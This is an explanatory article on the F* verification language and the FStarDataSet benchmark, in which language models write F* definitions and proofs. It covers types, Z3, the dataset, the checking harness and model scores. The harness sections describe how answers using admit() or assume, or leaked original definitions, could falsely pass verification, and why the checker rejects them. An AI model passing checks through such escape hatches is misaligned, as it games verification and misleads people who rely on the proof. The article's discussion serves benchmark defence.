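# Language Models Writing Programs and Proofs in F*

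## How F* checks a program against its specification

F* (pronounced "F star") is a functional programming language and a proof assistant, a tool in which people write mathematical proofs that a computer checks. A programmer can state in a function's type what the function must do. The compiler then accepts the function only if it can prove that the function does this for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. F* leaves much of the proving to Z3, an SMT solver, a program that automatically searches for proofs of logical formulas about integers, arrays and similar objects. When Z3 finds no proof, the programmer has to help, which takes skill and a great deal of time.

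Language models, which learn from large amounts of text and code to continue the text they are given, write programs quickly but don't guarantee that the programs are correct. In *Towards Neural Synthesis for SMT-Assisted Proof-Oriented Programming*, Chakraborty, Ebner and colleagues (2024) argued that language models and languages like F* could each make up for a weakness of the other. If a model writes its code in such a language, nobody has to trust the model, provided that a person can read the specification and confirm that it describes what was wanted. A model that can write proofs would also let people use these languages without the expertise they now require.

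### Types as specifications

In most programming languages a type describes a kind of data, such as an integer, a piece of text or a list. F* has these types too, and `int` is the type of all integers, with no largest one. But an F* programmer can also narrow a type with a condition. The type `nat` of natural numbers is an example:

```
let nat = x:int{x >= 0}
```

The refinement type `x:int{x >= 0}` contains the integers that are at least 0. *Getting off the ground*, an early chapter of F*'s online manual, defines the even numbers as `x:int{x % 2 = 0}`, where `%` gives the remainder after division. When a function's argument has a refinement, any code that calls the function must pass a value that satisfies it. Division in F* requires a nonzero divisor, for example, so a program that might divide by zero does not compile.

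F* also has dependent types, which can mention program values, so the type of a function's result can refer to its argument. For example, a function that adds 1 to its input has the type `int -> int`, which means only that it takes an integer and returns an integer. It also has the type `x:int -> y:int{y > x}`, which requires the result to exceed the input, and the type `x:int -> y:int{y = x + 1}`, which specifies the result exactly. All three types are correct for the same code, and the programmer chooses how precise to make the type.

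F* can accept an incorrect program if its specification is too weak. For example, if the type of `max` requires only that it take two integers and return an integer, F* accepts a function that always returns 0. The programmer can exclude this function by requiring the result to be at least as large as both arguments and equal to one of them.

The same thing happens with sorting, on a larger scale. F*'s *Case Study* on the Quicksort algorithm starts from a specification with two requirements: the output is in increasing order, and a number occurs in the output exactly when it occurs in the input. This looks complete, but a function that turned the list 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 would satisfy it, because the specification does not mention how often a number occurs. The tutorial repairs this with a function `count`, which gives the number of times a value appears in a list. Two lists are permutations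 of each other if every value has the same count in both. The result type of a sorting function on a list `l` then becomes

```
m:list int{sorted m /\ is_permutation l m}
```

where `/\` means "and". A function of this type returns, for every input list, a sorted permutation of that list. Quicksort has this type and so does merge sort. The type fixes the answer and leaves the method (and the running time) open.

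### From types to queries

Suppose that a function receives an even number `x`, has to return an even number, and returns `x + 2`. Type-checking this function means proving something about arithmetic. F* can treat `x` as an ordinary integer for the purpose of adding 2 to it, but it must then show that the sum meets the condition for even numbers. Chakraborty and colleagues give the resulting formula:

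∀ (x : int). x % 2 = 0 ⟹ (x + 2) % 2 = 0

This formula means that for every integer x, if x is divisible by 2, then so is x + 2. F* sends the negation of the formula to Z3, along with logical descriptions of the definitions it might depend on. Z3 searches for a counterexample, an even x for which x + 2 is odd. When Z3 proves that none exists, it returns `unsat`, short for "unsatisfiable", and F* accepts the function. According to the F* manual's chapter on Z3, the descriptions of the basic modules that F* includes with every program take up about 150,000 lines.

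In many other dependently typed languages, the only way to establish a fact is to construct an explicit proof of it. F* does not construct one for facts that Z3 establishes. According to F*'s *Interfacing with an SMT solver*, users therefore rely on Z3 and the translation from F* into Z3's logic, as well as on the type-checker's own rules.

Z3 may fail to prove a claim because the claim is false. For example, if the programmer gives the add-one function the result type `nat` but allows any integer as input, the claim fails for −5, and F* reports that the solver could not prove the query. A true claim can produce the same report, because the formulas F* generates belong to a logic in which no procedure can decide every case. Z3 therefore uses heuristics and may stop without an answer. F* then rejects the definition, and the programmer or language model has to find out whether the program is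 wrong or the proof is missing a step.

Recursive functions are a common cause of such failures. A solver might never stop if it could keep replacing a recursive function by its definition, so F* sets a limit on these replacements, called fuel. With fuel of 1, Z3 cannot prove that the factorial of 1 equals 1, because it can reduce the factorial of 1 to 1 times the factorial of 0 but has no fuel left to compute the factorial of 0. More fuel fixes this case but makes the search larger.

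Other failures come from the translation into Z3's logic, which loses some information about unnamed functions. In the Quicksort tutorial, one version of the proof fails because the unnamed function `fun x -> pivot <= x` appears in both the program and the proof, and Z3 cannot establish that the two copies are identical. The proof succeeds if both are written as the equivalent `(<=) pivot`, a change that a beginner would have no mathematical reason to try.

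Z3's search can also be unstable. A small change in the wording of a query may alter the search so that Z3 no longer finds a proof it found before. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2025) suggest that some instability may be unavoidable because SMT solvers need heuristics to be fast, but they expect that dedicated engineering could stabilise the heuristics that already work well.

### What the programmer adds

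Programmers usually handle a hard claim by breaking it into easier ones. A programmer can place an assertion, `assert p`, in the middle of a definition, and F* tries to prove `p` there before the program runs. Assertions give Z3 intermediate steps, and moving one up or down shows the programmer where a fact becomes provable. For larger steps, the programmer writes a lemma, a definition whose type is a logical statement and whose body is the proof, and calls it like any other function wherever the fact is needed. The first Quicksort proof in the tutorial uses three lemmas: one about splitting a list around a chosen element (the pivot), one about joining two sorted lists with the pivot between them, and one about which elements a joined list contains.

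Recursive functions in F*'s core language also need a proof that they terminate, both to avoid programs that hang and to keep the logic consistent. F* has a type `False` with no members, which stands for a statement that has no proof. A function declared to return a `False` could simply call itself forever and never have to produce one. *Proof-Oriented Programming in F\**, the manual in book form, uses this example to show that if F* accepted such functions, every statement would be provable, because anything follows from a proof of `False`.

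To rule them out, F* requires a measure, a quantity that gets smaller at every recursive call and cannot get smaller forever. F* often finds a suitable measure by itself, but for Quicksort the programmer states it, as `decreases (length l)`, and must then give Z3 enough information to prove that it decreases. Quicksort removes the pivot, divides the remaining elements into two lists and sorts each of them. The type of the dividing function therefore states that the lengths of its two results add up to the length of its input. Z3 can then prove that both lists are shorter than the original.

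### One lemma, line by line

Sorting programs that work by splitting and joining lists need a fact about joining: the number of times a value occurs in two lists put end to end is the sum of the numbers of times it occurs in each. The F* tutorial calls this lemma `append_count`. It concerns two functions, which appear here with the same content as in the F* tutorial's file on permutations but with more readable variable names:

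```
let rec append #a (xs ys:list a) : list a =
  match xs with
  | [] -> ys
  | first :: rest -> first :: append rest ys

let rec count (#a:eqtype) (v:a) (xs:list a) : nat =
  match xs with
  | [] -> 0
  | first :: rest ->
    (if first = v then 1 else 0) + count v rest
```

The symbol `[]` is the empty list, and `first :: rest` is a list with a first element and a remainder. To append `ys` to an empty list gives `ys`; otherwise the first element of `xs` stays in front and the function continues with the remainder. Counting adds 1 for each element equal to `v`. The word `eqtype` restricts the elements to types whose values a program can compare for equality. The lemma is short:

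```
let rec append_count (#a:eqtype) (v:a) (xs ys:list a)
  : Lemma (count v (append xs ys) = count v xs + count v ys)
  = match xs with
    | [] -> ()
    | first :: rest -> append_count v rest ys
```

The first line names the lemma and its inputs, a value `v` and two lists. The inputs are arbitrary, so a proof covers every value and every pair of lists. The second line is the statement to prove. Together these two lines form the goal type. A language model asked to prove the lemma receives the goal type and has to write the proof, which is everything after the equals sign.

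The proof is by induction on the first list. It proves the statement for the empty list, then shows that if the statement holds for a list's tail, it holds for the whole list. `match xs with` separates the two cases.

In the first case, `xs` is empty and the proof is `()`, a value that carries no information. Z3 can prove this case without help from the programmer. Appending `ys` to the empty list gives `ys`, and `v` occurs 0 times in the empty list, so the statement reduces to `count v ys = 0 + count v ys`.

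In the second case the lemma calls itself on `rest`. A mathematician would call this using the induction hypothesis. The call gives Z3 the fact that

count v (append rest ys) = count v rest + count v ys

F* lets the lemma call itself on `rest` because `rest` is part of `xs` and therefore smaller, so the chain of calls must end at the empty list. Without that check, the lemma could call itself on `xs` again, making the proof circular.

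Z3 fills in the remainder. Write d for the number that `first` contributes to the count, which is 1 if `first` equals `v` and 0 otherwise. Then

count v (append xs ys)
= d + count v (append rest ys), by the definitions of `append` and `count`
= d + count v rest + count v ys, by the recursive call
= count v xs + count v ys, by the definition of `count`

None of these steps appears in the F* source. Z3 never needs to replace a function with its definition more than one level deep, so a fuel of 1 is enough.

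If the author had written `()` in the second case as well, Z3 could still take the first of the three steps, but it would then have to prove a claim about `append rest ys` that is the lemma itself for a list one element shorter. More fuel would only postpone the problem, since the list may have any length. Z3 does not do induction by itself, so a person or a model has to contribute the call to `append_count`, which is the only idea the proof needs from them.

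### Escape hatches

F* lets programmers leave gaps while they work on a long proof. The statement `assume p` makes F* treat `p` as true without proof. The expression `admit()` is stronger because it can replace any missing definition or proof, whatever its type. For example, F* accepts a function whose type claims that the square of every integer is greater than 0 if the function's body is `admit()`, even though the claim is false for 0.

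These constructs are useful during development. *Sliding admit verification style*, a page on the F* wiki, recommends placing an `admit()` early in a long function, confirming that everything before it checks, and then moving it down gradually to find the part that fails. The page also warns that if the whole body of a function `f` is `admit()`, F* passes it to Z3 as the real definition of `f`. Z3 can then prove that `f` returns the same result for every input, which the programmer surely did not intend.

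A finished proof must not contain constructs such as `assume` and `admit()`. If a proof uses `assume`, the compiler has shown at most that the conclusion follows if the assumption is true, and anything follows from a false assumption. A lemma whose whole body is `admit()` has no proof. The compiler accepts `admit()` as an answer to any exercise, so a test that checks only whether the compiler accepts a model's answer would give it full marks. Chakraborty and colleagues made their checker reject answers that use such constructs.

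### Memory and concurrency in Pulse

The functions so far compute a result and change nothing else, whereas much systems software overwrites memory and runs several threads at once. Pulse, a language embedded in F*, handles such programs with separation logic, in which a statement about memory also expresses ownership of it. The assertion `pts_to x 5` means that the memory cell `x` contains 5 and that the code owns the cell. Joining two such assertions with `**`, the separating conjunction, means that both hold and that they concern separate pieces of memory. F*'s *Pulse*, the introduction to this part of the manual, has a function that increases two cells `x` and `y` by 1 in parallel. Its precondition is `pts_to x 'i ** pts_to y 'j`, where `'i` and `'j` stand for the initial contents. If `x` and `y` were the same cell, the two threads could interfere and one increase might get lost, but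 the `**` excludes that case. It also lets a proof about a function cover only the memory that function owns, because a function that owns only `x` cannot affect anything else its caller owns. F*'s *Pulse Basics* demonstrates this principle, called the frame rule.

Pulse goes through a function one memory operation at a time, tracking what the code owns and what each cell contains. F*'s *Mutable References* explains that Pulse calls the SMT solver along the way, for instance to show that `v + v` equals `2 * v`. A loop may run any number of times, so the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a condition that is true before the first pass and that each pass preserves. Proofs about memory often need ghost state, meaning values used in the proof but absent from the running program, such as the initial contents `'i` above. They can also use ghost functions, which F*'s *Ghost Computations* describes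 as proof steps that turn one description of memory into an equivalent one. *PulseCore* (Ebner, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) sets out the logic underneath Pulse and tests it on more than 31,000 lines of verified code.

### The cost of proofs, and two ways of using a model

Widely used products run code from F* projects. Linux, Firefox and Python have used code from HACL*, a library of verified cryptographic algorithms. The Windows kernel uses parsers generated by EverParse, which read incoming binary data and check its format. These products do not run the proofs, so the proofs take work to write but do not slow the software. Karamel translates a subset of F* into C, and F* can also produce OCaml. F*'s *A proof-oriented language & verification framework* shows a function for appending lists before and after translation to OCaml. In F*, the function's type includes the length of the result,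 while the OCaml version is an ordinary list function.

That cost is high. Researchers who build verified systems in F* and related languages report writing around 3 to 5 lines of proof for each line of verified code, Chakraborty and colleagues note, even with an SMT solver doing much of the reasoning. At that rate a program of 10,000 lines brings with it another 30,000 to 50,000 lines that only the compiler will ever use. (Dafny, a verification language that will return for comparison, also relies on an SMT solver but cannot express some of the dependently typed definitions that F* allows.)

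There are two basic ways to use a language model for this. Prompting means giving an existing model a text that describes the task, here the goal type and other definitions that may help, and taking its reply as a candidate definition, without changing the model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the task, here goal types paired with the definitions people wrote for them, to adjust its parameters. Chakraborty and colleagues tried both. Fine-tuning requires a large stock of verified F* code in a form that lets a program check each definition separately.

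## The corpus mined from verified F* projects

Before 2024, researchers who tried language models on SMT-assisted languages had hand-made problem sets of a few hundred problems at most, often introductory algorithms. Researchers working on proof assistants such as Coq, where a person builds a proof from a sequence of commands called tactics, had far more data. CoqGym, for example, draws on hundreds of Coq projects with over 70,000 tactic scripts. Chakraborty and colleagues at Microsoft Research built a comparable resource for F* by turning existing verified software into problems.

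The corpus, FStarDataSet, is a snapshot of eight open-source projects from November 2023. The projects have 2,060 source files with about 600,000 lines of code, from which the group extracted 32,054 top-level definitions. For each one, a model receives the type and has to write the definition, which F* then checks. Every problem has at least one solution, because somebody has already written it, and most of the specifications come from software that engineers needed for other purposes.

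General collections of code contain very little F*. Zhang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Building A Proof-Oriented Programmer That Is 64% Better Than GPT-4o*, count about 29,600 F* files in The Stack v2, a public training dataset of over 3 billion files. The dataset has 80.6 million Python files.

### The eight projects

The corpus's copy of HACL*, the cryptographic library, includes ValeCrypt, a library of verified assembly code, and EverCrypt, a cryptographic provider that applications call for operations such as encryption. Cryptography suits this kind of verification because a published standard usually fixes the right output for every input. The specification can be a simple, slow mathematical function, and the proof shows that the code people run, which has to be fast, agrees with it. EverCrypt's developers report about 3 lines of proof for each line of code, compared with about 20 for seL4,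 an operating-system kernel that its developers verified in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

EverParse generates its parsers from descriptions of binary formats. Parsers are a natural target for verification because their input often comes from untrusted sources, and attackers can exploit a parser that reads past the end of a malformed message. EverParse also has functions that turn messages into bytes, and other projects in the corpus prove lemmas about the results. One such lemma is about packet headers in QUIC, a protocol for sending data over the internet. It states that a header belongs to a "retry" packet exactly when three particular bits in its first byte are all 1. This is obvious to a person who knows the format, but the proof is more awkward because it has to connect the header to its first byte through several functions whose names only an EverParse user would know.

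The QUIC lemma comes from EverQuic-Crypto, a verified implementation of QUIC's packet and header protection. The miTLS-F* project is a partially verified reference implementation of TLS, the protocol that secures most web connections. Merkle-tree implements a tree of hashes, used to detect changes to stored data, for Azure CCF, a confidential computing system. Steel is a library for verifying concurrent programs with separation logic, which Pulse also uses. The last two projects are the F* repository, which contains the compiler, standard library and examples, and Karamel, which contains the translator to C and libraries that model C's types and loops.

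Most of this is low-level security software or the tools for building it. A model trained on the corpus is therefore trained on a lot of code about bytes, machine integers and memory, and a model's score on the corpus may not predict how well it would do on other kinds of programs, such as a verified compiler or a textbook algorithm.

### From a build to separate problems

Chakraborty and colleagues built all eight projects with the same versions of F* and Z3. When F* verifies a source file, it writes a `.checked` file, a compiled record that later builds can load without repeating the proofs. The group collected these files with metadata about each definition, including the other definitions it depends on and the compiler settings used to verify it. The settings matter because a proof that succeeds with a fuel of 2 may fail with a fuel of 1. F* does not keep them by default. According to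 FStarLang's *fstar_dataset*, the repository with the extraction tools, the option `--record_options` makes F* store them in the `.checked` file.

According to the dataset's documentation, *FStarDataSet*, each record contains the goal type, the original definition, the file context, the opened modules, the solver settings and the "ideal premises", which are the other definitions that the human author used in the solution. A model may receive anything in the record except the ideal premises and both stored forms of the original definition.

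The group then removed duplicates, automatically generated code, data type definitions, and proofs that Z3 finds without help. A data type definition, such as one for binary trees, would make a poor problem because there is no specification to test it against.

Removing the lemmas that Z3 proves alone makes the set harder. The body of such a lemma is `()`. A lemma that an even number plus 2 is even would be one example. If these lemmas had stayed in, a model could have solved all of them by answering `()` to every proof problem, without having learned anything about proofs. The remaining lemmas need some contribution from the author, such as the recursive call in `append_count`, an assertion or a call to another lemma.

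This also means that a model's score on the corpus is lower than the share of a real project's lemmas that the model and Z3 could prove between them. Suppose that a project has 100 lemmas and Z3 proves 40 of them alone. A model that proves 20 of the other 60 would score 33%, yet the programmer would have only 40 lemmas left to prove by hand. (These numbers are invented. Chakraborty and colleagues do not report how many proofs they removed.)

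### The checking harness

F* cannot check a definition without the code it depends on. The type of `append_count` uses `append` and `count`, and in a larger project those would depend on further definitions in other files. The harness, a set of scripts around F*, starts F*, loads what the definition needs, and keeps the process running so that a program can submit candidates one after another and receive either acceptance or an error message for each.

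The group had to solve four problems to get reliable results. The developers of LeanDojo had met much the same ones when they built a similar toolkit for the proof assistant Lean. One was name resolution. F* programmers mostly use short names, and several modules may define the same one. For example, the standard library has a `length` function for lists and another for sequences. The meaning of `length` in a file depends on which modules the file has opened and in what order, so the harness has to open the right modules in the right order. Otherwise, F* may reject a correct answer.

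The harness also has to hide the original definition. The compiled project already contains a finished `append_count`, so if the harness loaded the whole file, a model could "prove" the lemma by calling the existing version under its full name. Even without such a call, Z3 may use the original lemma to prove the new copy if F* includes it among the definitions it describes to Z3. The answer `()` could then pass, and a reader would see no forbidden call in it.

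The group closed both routes by adding a feature to F* that loads a `.checked` file only up to the definition under test. The candidate can then use exactly the definitions available to the original author. Making this efficient took more work than any other part of the harness.

The harness has to reject answers that contain escape hatches such as `admit()`. It also has to load the files in a consistent state, which is difficult because they come from projects that weren't designed to be combined. Some files share names with files in other projects, and some projects set conflicting compiler options.

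If the harness fails to hide the original definition or to catch escape hatches, it produces false passes, marking wrong answers as correct. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that these failures are hard to notice during development. When name resolution or loading goes wrong, F* usually rejects code that was already verified, so developers can see that something is broken, whereas a false pass only raises the score. Running the original definitions through the harness does not reveal false passes either, since those definitions should pass anyway. Developers have to test the harness with answers they know to be wrong.

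The group ran the original definitions through the harness to find out which ones F* would accept again in isolation. F* accepted 90%, and the other 10% failed partly because Z3's search is unstable. All the experiments use only the definitions that passed. This is fair, because no model should lose points on a problem where the project's own answer fails. But it probably also removes some of the most fragile proofs, which are among those that take programmers the most time.

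### The task and its score

The task is to write a definition that has the goal type. The model does not choose the specification or decide how to divide a large proof into lemmas. In a typical F* file, the helper lemmas for a difficult theorem appear above it, so a model that receives the file context also receives much of the author's plan for the proof. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore say that finding suitable specifications, decompositions and auxiliary lemmas is outside the scope of their methods.

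The goal type can also contain hints. For example, the type of Quicksort includes the clause `decreases (length l)`, from which a model can infer that the solution is recursive and that the list gets shorter at each call. The group thinks a programmer writing the function would already know this.

The measure of success is verify@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of k generated definitions type-checks. Suppose that a model makes five attempts at each of four problems:

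| Problem | Attempts that type-check |
|---|---|
| A | all five |
| B | only the fourth |
| C | none |
| D | the first and the third |

If only the first attempt counts, the model solves A and D, so verify@1 is 50%. With all five attempts, it also solves B, so verify@5 is 75%. A and B count equally toward verify@5, even though the model is much more reliable on A.

In ordinary programming, a score based on the best of several attempts can be misleading, because the user may have no way to tell which attempt is right. F* checks each attempt against the specification, so a user can generate ten candidates and ignore those that fail, though generating and checking them takes more computing time. How useful an accepted candidate is depends on the specification.

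### Training and test files

Chakraborty and colleagues divided the corpus into a training set, a validation set (for choosing the best version of a model during training) and two test sets. They kept all definitions from a file in the same set. If a file is in the training set, so is every file it depends on.

A random division might put the file that proves a lemma into the test set and a file that uses the lemma into the training set, so the model would learn something about the lemma before the test. The rule prevents this, but it also makes the training and test files somewhat different. The training set contains the basic files of each project, on which the others build, while the test files may come later in the chain of dependencies. Definitions average 11.4 lines in the intra-project test set, compared with 8.7 in the training set.

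The intra-project test takes its problems from the same six projects as the training set. The cross-project test consists of EverQuic-Crypto and miTLS-F*, which supply no training files, so it should show whether a model has learned F* in general or only patterns specific to particular projects. However, the cross-project test is not completely separate from the training projects. For example, its lemma about QUIC headers relies on functions from EverParse, one of the training projects.

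After removing duplicates, Chakraborty and colleagues still found 343 definitions in the intra-project test (5.8% of its problems) and 7 in the cross-project test (0.4%) that also occur in the training set under another name. They argue that this is realistic because developers often reuse code, and that the surrounding context differs anyway. However, a model could gain several percentage points on the intra-project test by copying.

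The split only prevents test examples from leaking into the group's own training data. All eight projects are public on GitHub, and the group thinks GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the large models it prompted, were very likely trained on parts of both test sets.

### Three classes of problem

An accepted answer proves more when the goal type is more precise, so the group sorted the definitions into three classes by type.

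Simply typed definitions have types in which no part depends on a program value, such as `int -> int`. Simple refinements still count, so `nat -> nat` is in this class. A function of this type takes a natural number and returns a natural number, and the type requires nothing else. The function that ignores its input and always returns 42 satisfies it:

```
fun _ -> 42
```

If the original definition computed, say, the size of a buffer, this answer would count as a solution but be useless to the project. The class also includes functions that work for any type of data, such as one that applies a given function to every element of a list. That function's simple type allows an answer that always returns the empty list.

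Proofs are definitions whose types are logical statements. Each has at most one solution, in the sense that F*'s logic can prove any two solutions equal. Two people might prove `append_count` differently, one with a single recursive call and the other with a page of assertions, but both definitions take the same inputs and return `()`, so no program could distinguish between them by running them. A model therefore can't pass with a trivial answer unless the statement itself is trivial or wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues expected this class to be the hardest, since it requires proving a theorem in one go.

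The remaining definitions are classed as dependently typed, and their specifications range from weak to exact. The type `x:int -> y:int{y > x}` accepts a function that adds 1 or 2, whereas the type of a sorting function may determine the output completely and leave only the choice of algorithm. The data do not separate these cases, so a person may still need to review an accepted answer in this class.

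The classes are distributed as follows in version 1:

| Class | Training | Validation | Intra-project test | Cross-project test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simply typed | 6,736 | 434 | 1,248 | 149 | 8,567 |
| Dependently typed | 12,047 | 764 | 3,111 | 1,431 | 17,353 |
| Proofs | 3,996 | 343 | 1,606 | 189 | 6,134 |
| All | 22,779 | 1,541 | 5,965 | 1,769 | 32,054 |

Together, the sets contain 1,720 of the corpus's 2,060 files. Perhaps the filters removed every definition in the other 340.

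The intra-project and cross-project tests differ in their mix of problems as well as in how familiar the projects are. Proofs make up 27% of the intra-project test but only 11% of the cross-project test, where 81% of the problems are dependently typed. A model's overall scores on the two tests therefore reflect both this mix and its ability to deal with unfamiliar code.

### Version 2

Chakraborty and colleagues later extended the corpus to 54,404 definitions and about 940,000 lines from 12 projects. Version 2 also includes new and changed definitions from the original eight projects. Microsoft's *FStarDataSet-V2* describes the four new projects. Starmada is a framework for proofs about concurrent programs on hardware that may reorder memory operations. Zeta is a verified monitor for services that store data. Dice-star implements a protocol that embedded devices use at startup to measure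 the software they are about to run. Noise-star is a verified compiler that produces implementations of the Noise protocols, which two parties use to agree on a secret key.

The cross-project test grew most, from 1,769 definitions to 16,442, while the intra-project test became slightly smaller. The mix of problems changed too:

| Test set | Definitions | Simply typed | Dependently typed | Proofs |
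|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, intra-project | 5,965 | 20.9% | 52.2% | 26.9% |
| Version 1, cross-project | 1,769 | 8.4% | 80.9% | 10.7% |
| Version 2, intra-project | 5,097 | 30.1% | 46.4% | 23.5% |
| Version 2, cross-project | 16,442 | 44.3% | 36.9% | 18.8% |

The percentages follow from the group's counts. (For simply typed problems in the version 2 intra-project test, the text of the paper gives 33.5%, which does not match its own table.)

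Simply typed problems make up 44.3% of the cross-project test in version 2, up from 8.4% in version 1. This change alone could raise a model's score. A hypothetical model that solves 60% of simply typed problems, 40% of dependently typed ones and 25% of proofs would score 40% on the version 1 cross-project test and 46% on the version 2 test. Anyone comparing results between the versions should therefore do so class by class.

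The average length of a definition in the training set fell from 8.7 lines in version 1 to 4.1 in version 2, and the new projects cannot account for all of the drop. Multiplying the average by the number of definitions gives about 197,000 lines in version 1 and 128,000 in version 2, even though the group kept every version 1 training file in the training set. Either the group changed how it counts lines, or many of the definitions changed. The paper does not explain the difference. It also does not name the projects in the new cross-project test, and its table assigns six of the twelve projects to training and two to that test, leaving four unassigned.

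Microsoft Research's page for the paper by Chakraborty and colleagues dates both versions of the dataset September 23, 2024, and lists no later release. The build script in FStarLang's extraction repository covers 14 projects, two more than version 2 contains. Each version has its own release of the checker, with fixed copies of F* and Z3, so researchers can repeat an old measurement exactly. But the answers have been public for two years, and a recent model may well have seen them during training. Researchers who want fresh problems can run the extraction tools on other F* code. They can also have language models write new problems and keep the solutions that F* accepts, as Zhang and colleagues did.

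## Fine-tuned and prompted models on the first benchmark

Chakraborty and colleagues used version 1 of the corpus to compare prompting with fine-tuning. They released their results in 2024 and presented them at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2025. Newer models have long since replaced the ones they tested, so the scores are a historical baseline and don't show what language models can do with F* today. By February 2025, Zhang and colleagues were comparing their own model with GPT-4o, which is newer than the models in the 2024 study.

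### The experiment

The group prompted five models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are large general-purpose models that the group used through OpenAI's online service. The other three, Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), Orca-2 (7 billion) and StarCoder (15.5 billion), were small enough to run on local machines. The group also fine-tuned these three, which makes eight runs in total.

Every prompt contained the goal type, part of the file context, related examples from the training set and the names of premises that the solution might need, followed by instructions and the opening of the definition. Every model had a limit of 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments). The file context could take up 500 of these, the related examples 400, the premises 300 and the answer 500. An average definition in the intra-project test has 124 tokens, so the file context had room for about four definitions.

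Each model made ten attempts at each problem, with some randomness so that the attempts differed. The models did not receive F*'s error messages and could not correct a failed attempt.

Fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for an original definition with tokens y₁, …, yₙ is

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss is low if the model gives a high probability to each token of the original definition, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The calculation does not use F*. The model learns to reproduce what a person wrote, and giving a high probability to a different proof that F* would also accept does not lower the loss.

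To save memory, the group used low-rank adaptation. This method keeps a large weight matrix W fixed, adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, and trains only A and B. For example, a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries, but if B has eight columns and A has eight rows, they have only 64,000 entries between them. The group trained Phi-2 for 10,000 steps, Orca-2 for 5,000 and StarCoder for 2,000, and each run took roughly the same time. They kept the version of each model with the lowest loss on the validation set.

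### The scores

The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one attempt and with ten.

| Run | Intra-project, verify@1 | Intra-project, verify@10 | Cross-project, verify@1 | Cross-project, verify@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 13.51 | 29.81 | 6.67 | 18.54 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 19.41 | 36.38 | 13.00 | 28.49 |
| Phi-2, prompted | 0.30 | 2.20 | 0.11 | 1.75 |
| Orca-2, prompted | 2.63 | 8.55 | 0.45 | 3.84 |
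| StarCoder, prompted | 1.89 | 12.27 | 0.73 | 6.90 |
| Phi-2, fine-tuned | 17.28 | 31.10 | 8.59 | 20.97 |
| Orca-2, fine-tuned | 14.90 | 30.61 | 7.74 | 18.37 |
| StarCoder, fine-tuned | 27.95 | 43.98 | 16.73 | 32.90 |
| All eight runs pooled | 38.76 | 55.34 | 27.13 | 45.56 |

Without fine-tuning, the small models failed at almost everything. Chakraborty and colleagues explain that none of the three had learned from F* code. StarCoder's training data did include OCaml, which looks similar to F*, and this may be why it did best of the three with ten attempts. Fine-tuning improved them greatly. Phi-2 rose from 2.20% to 31.10% on the intra-project test, slightly ahead of both GPT-3.5 and Orca-2, which is more than twice Phi-2's size.

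All eight runs did worse on the cross-project test. The group says one likely reason is that the related examples came only from the training set, which contains nothing from the two cross-project repositories. The different mix of simple definitions and proofs can't fully explain the drop, because the models also did worse within each class of problem.

Additional attempts helped less than one might expect. If fine-tuned StarCoder had the same 27.95% chance of solving every intra-project problem on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would solve

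1 − (1 − 0.2795)¹⁰ ≈ 96%

of the problems. The real figure was 43.98%, and the last five attempts added only 4.5 percentage points. StarCoder evidently solved some problems nearly every time and had little or no chance on many others.

The pooled score of 55.34% counts a problem as solved if any of the eight runs solved it. Each run had ten attempts, so each problem got up to 80 attempts. No single model came close to that score, though a user could obtain it by doing all eight runs.

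Pooling also has less effect than the final figure suggests. With one attempt from each of the eight runs, the pool solved 38.76% of the intra-project problems, while StarCoder alone solved 39.50% with five attempts. The group did not give StarCoder 80 attempts, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from using different models and how much from trying more often. The group suggests trying one or more cheap fine-tuned models first and turning to a large model only when they fail.

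### Results by class of problem

In every run, the models solved a slightly larger share of the simply typed problems than of the dependently typed ones, and the smallest share of the proofs. Chakraborty and colleagues designed the classes to reflect how hard it is to find a correct definition, and they regard this order as support for the classification. Fine-tuned StarCoder did best in all three classes on both tests.

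The order may also reflect how strict F*'s check is for each kind of problem, since simple types allow useless answers such as a function that always returns 42. The scores for simply typed problems therefore probably overstate how often the models write useful code, and the scores for proofs are more reliable.

One of the group's main claims is that models can automate "somewhere between a third and a half of proofs". That range fits fine-tuned StarCoder's scores on all problems together, which were 32.90% on the cross-project test and 43.98% on the intra-project test. But StarCoder did worst on proofs, so its score on proofs alone must have been lower on each test.

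### Why the attempts failed

The group sorted the failed attempts into three types. A syntax error means F* could not parse the definition, for instance because a bracket was missing. An "identifier not found" error means the definition used a name F* could not find. The remaining failures are semantic errors, where F* could parse the definition and find all its names but could not verify it. Some of these definitions used a value of the wrong type, and others led to a query that Z3 could not prove.

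Syntax errors were the most common type for GPT-3.5 and for the small models before fine-tuning. For GPT-4 and the fine-tuned models, the most common type was "identifier not found". StarCoder produced an example when it had to prove a lemma called `eqList_ok`. The lemma concerns a test for whether two lists are equal, built from a test for whether two elements are equal, and it states that the list test gives correct answers. StarCoder's proof contains the following step, in which `same_list` stands for a longer expression for the list test:

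```
let lemma_eq (xs ys:list a)
  : Lemma (same_list xs ys)
  = FStar.List.Tot.lemma_eq_intro same_list xs ys
```

F* rejects the definition because `FStar.List.Tot`, the standard library's module for list functions, has no `lemma_eq_intro`. The library has a lemma with that name in its module for sequences. The syntax is correct, and the step looks like something an F* programmer might write.

This proof would have failed even with the correct name. The step claims that the test succeeds for any two lists `xs` and `ys`, which is false for an empty list and a list with one element. F* parses a definition, then looks up the names, then checks the types, so it stopped before reaching this error. The group's classification records only the first stage that failed, so some of the attempts listed under "identifier not found" had more serious errors too.

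The order of the stages also helps explain why this error became the most common after fine-tuning. Syntax is the same in all F* code, so a model can learn it from the training set and use it anywhere. As syntax errors become rarer, more attempts reach the stage where F* looks up names, and training helps less there. The available names depend on the project and on the modules the file has opened, and a short prompt can show only a few of them. F* programmers name their lemmas in regular ways, so a model that has learned these patterns can easily produce a plausible name for a lemma that doesn't exist.

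The training objective probably also contributes to made-up names. If a model gets 99 of a definition's 100 tokens right and makes up part of one name, the loss is small, but F* rejects the whole definition. Fine-tuned Phi-2 made fewer of these errors when Chakraborty and colleagues gave it the names that the original author had used. They also suggest that a program that tracks which names are in scope could guide the model while it writes.

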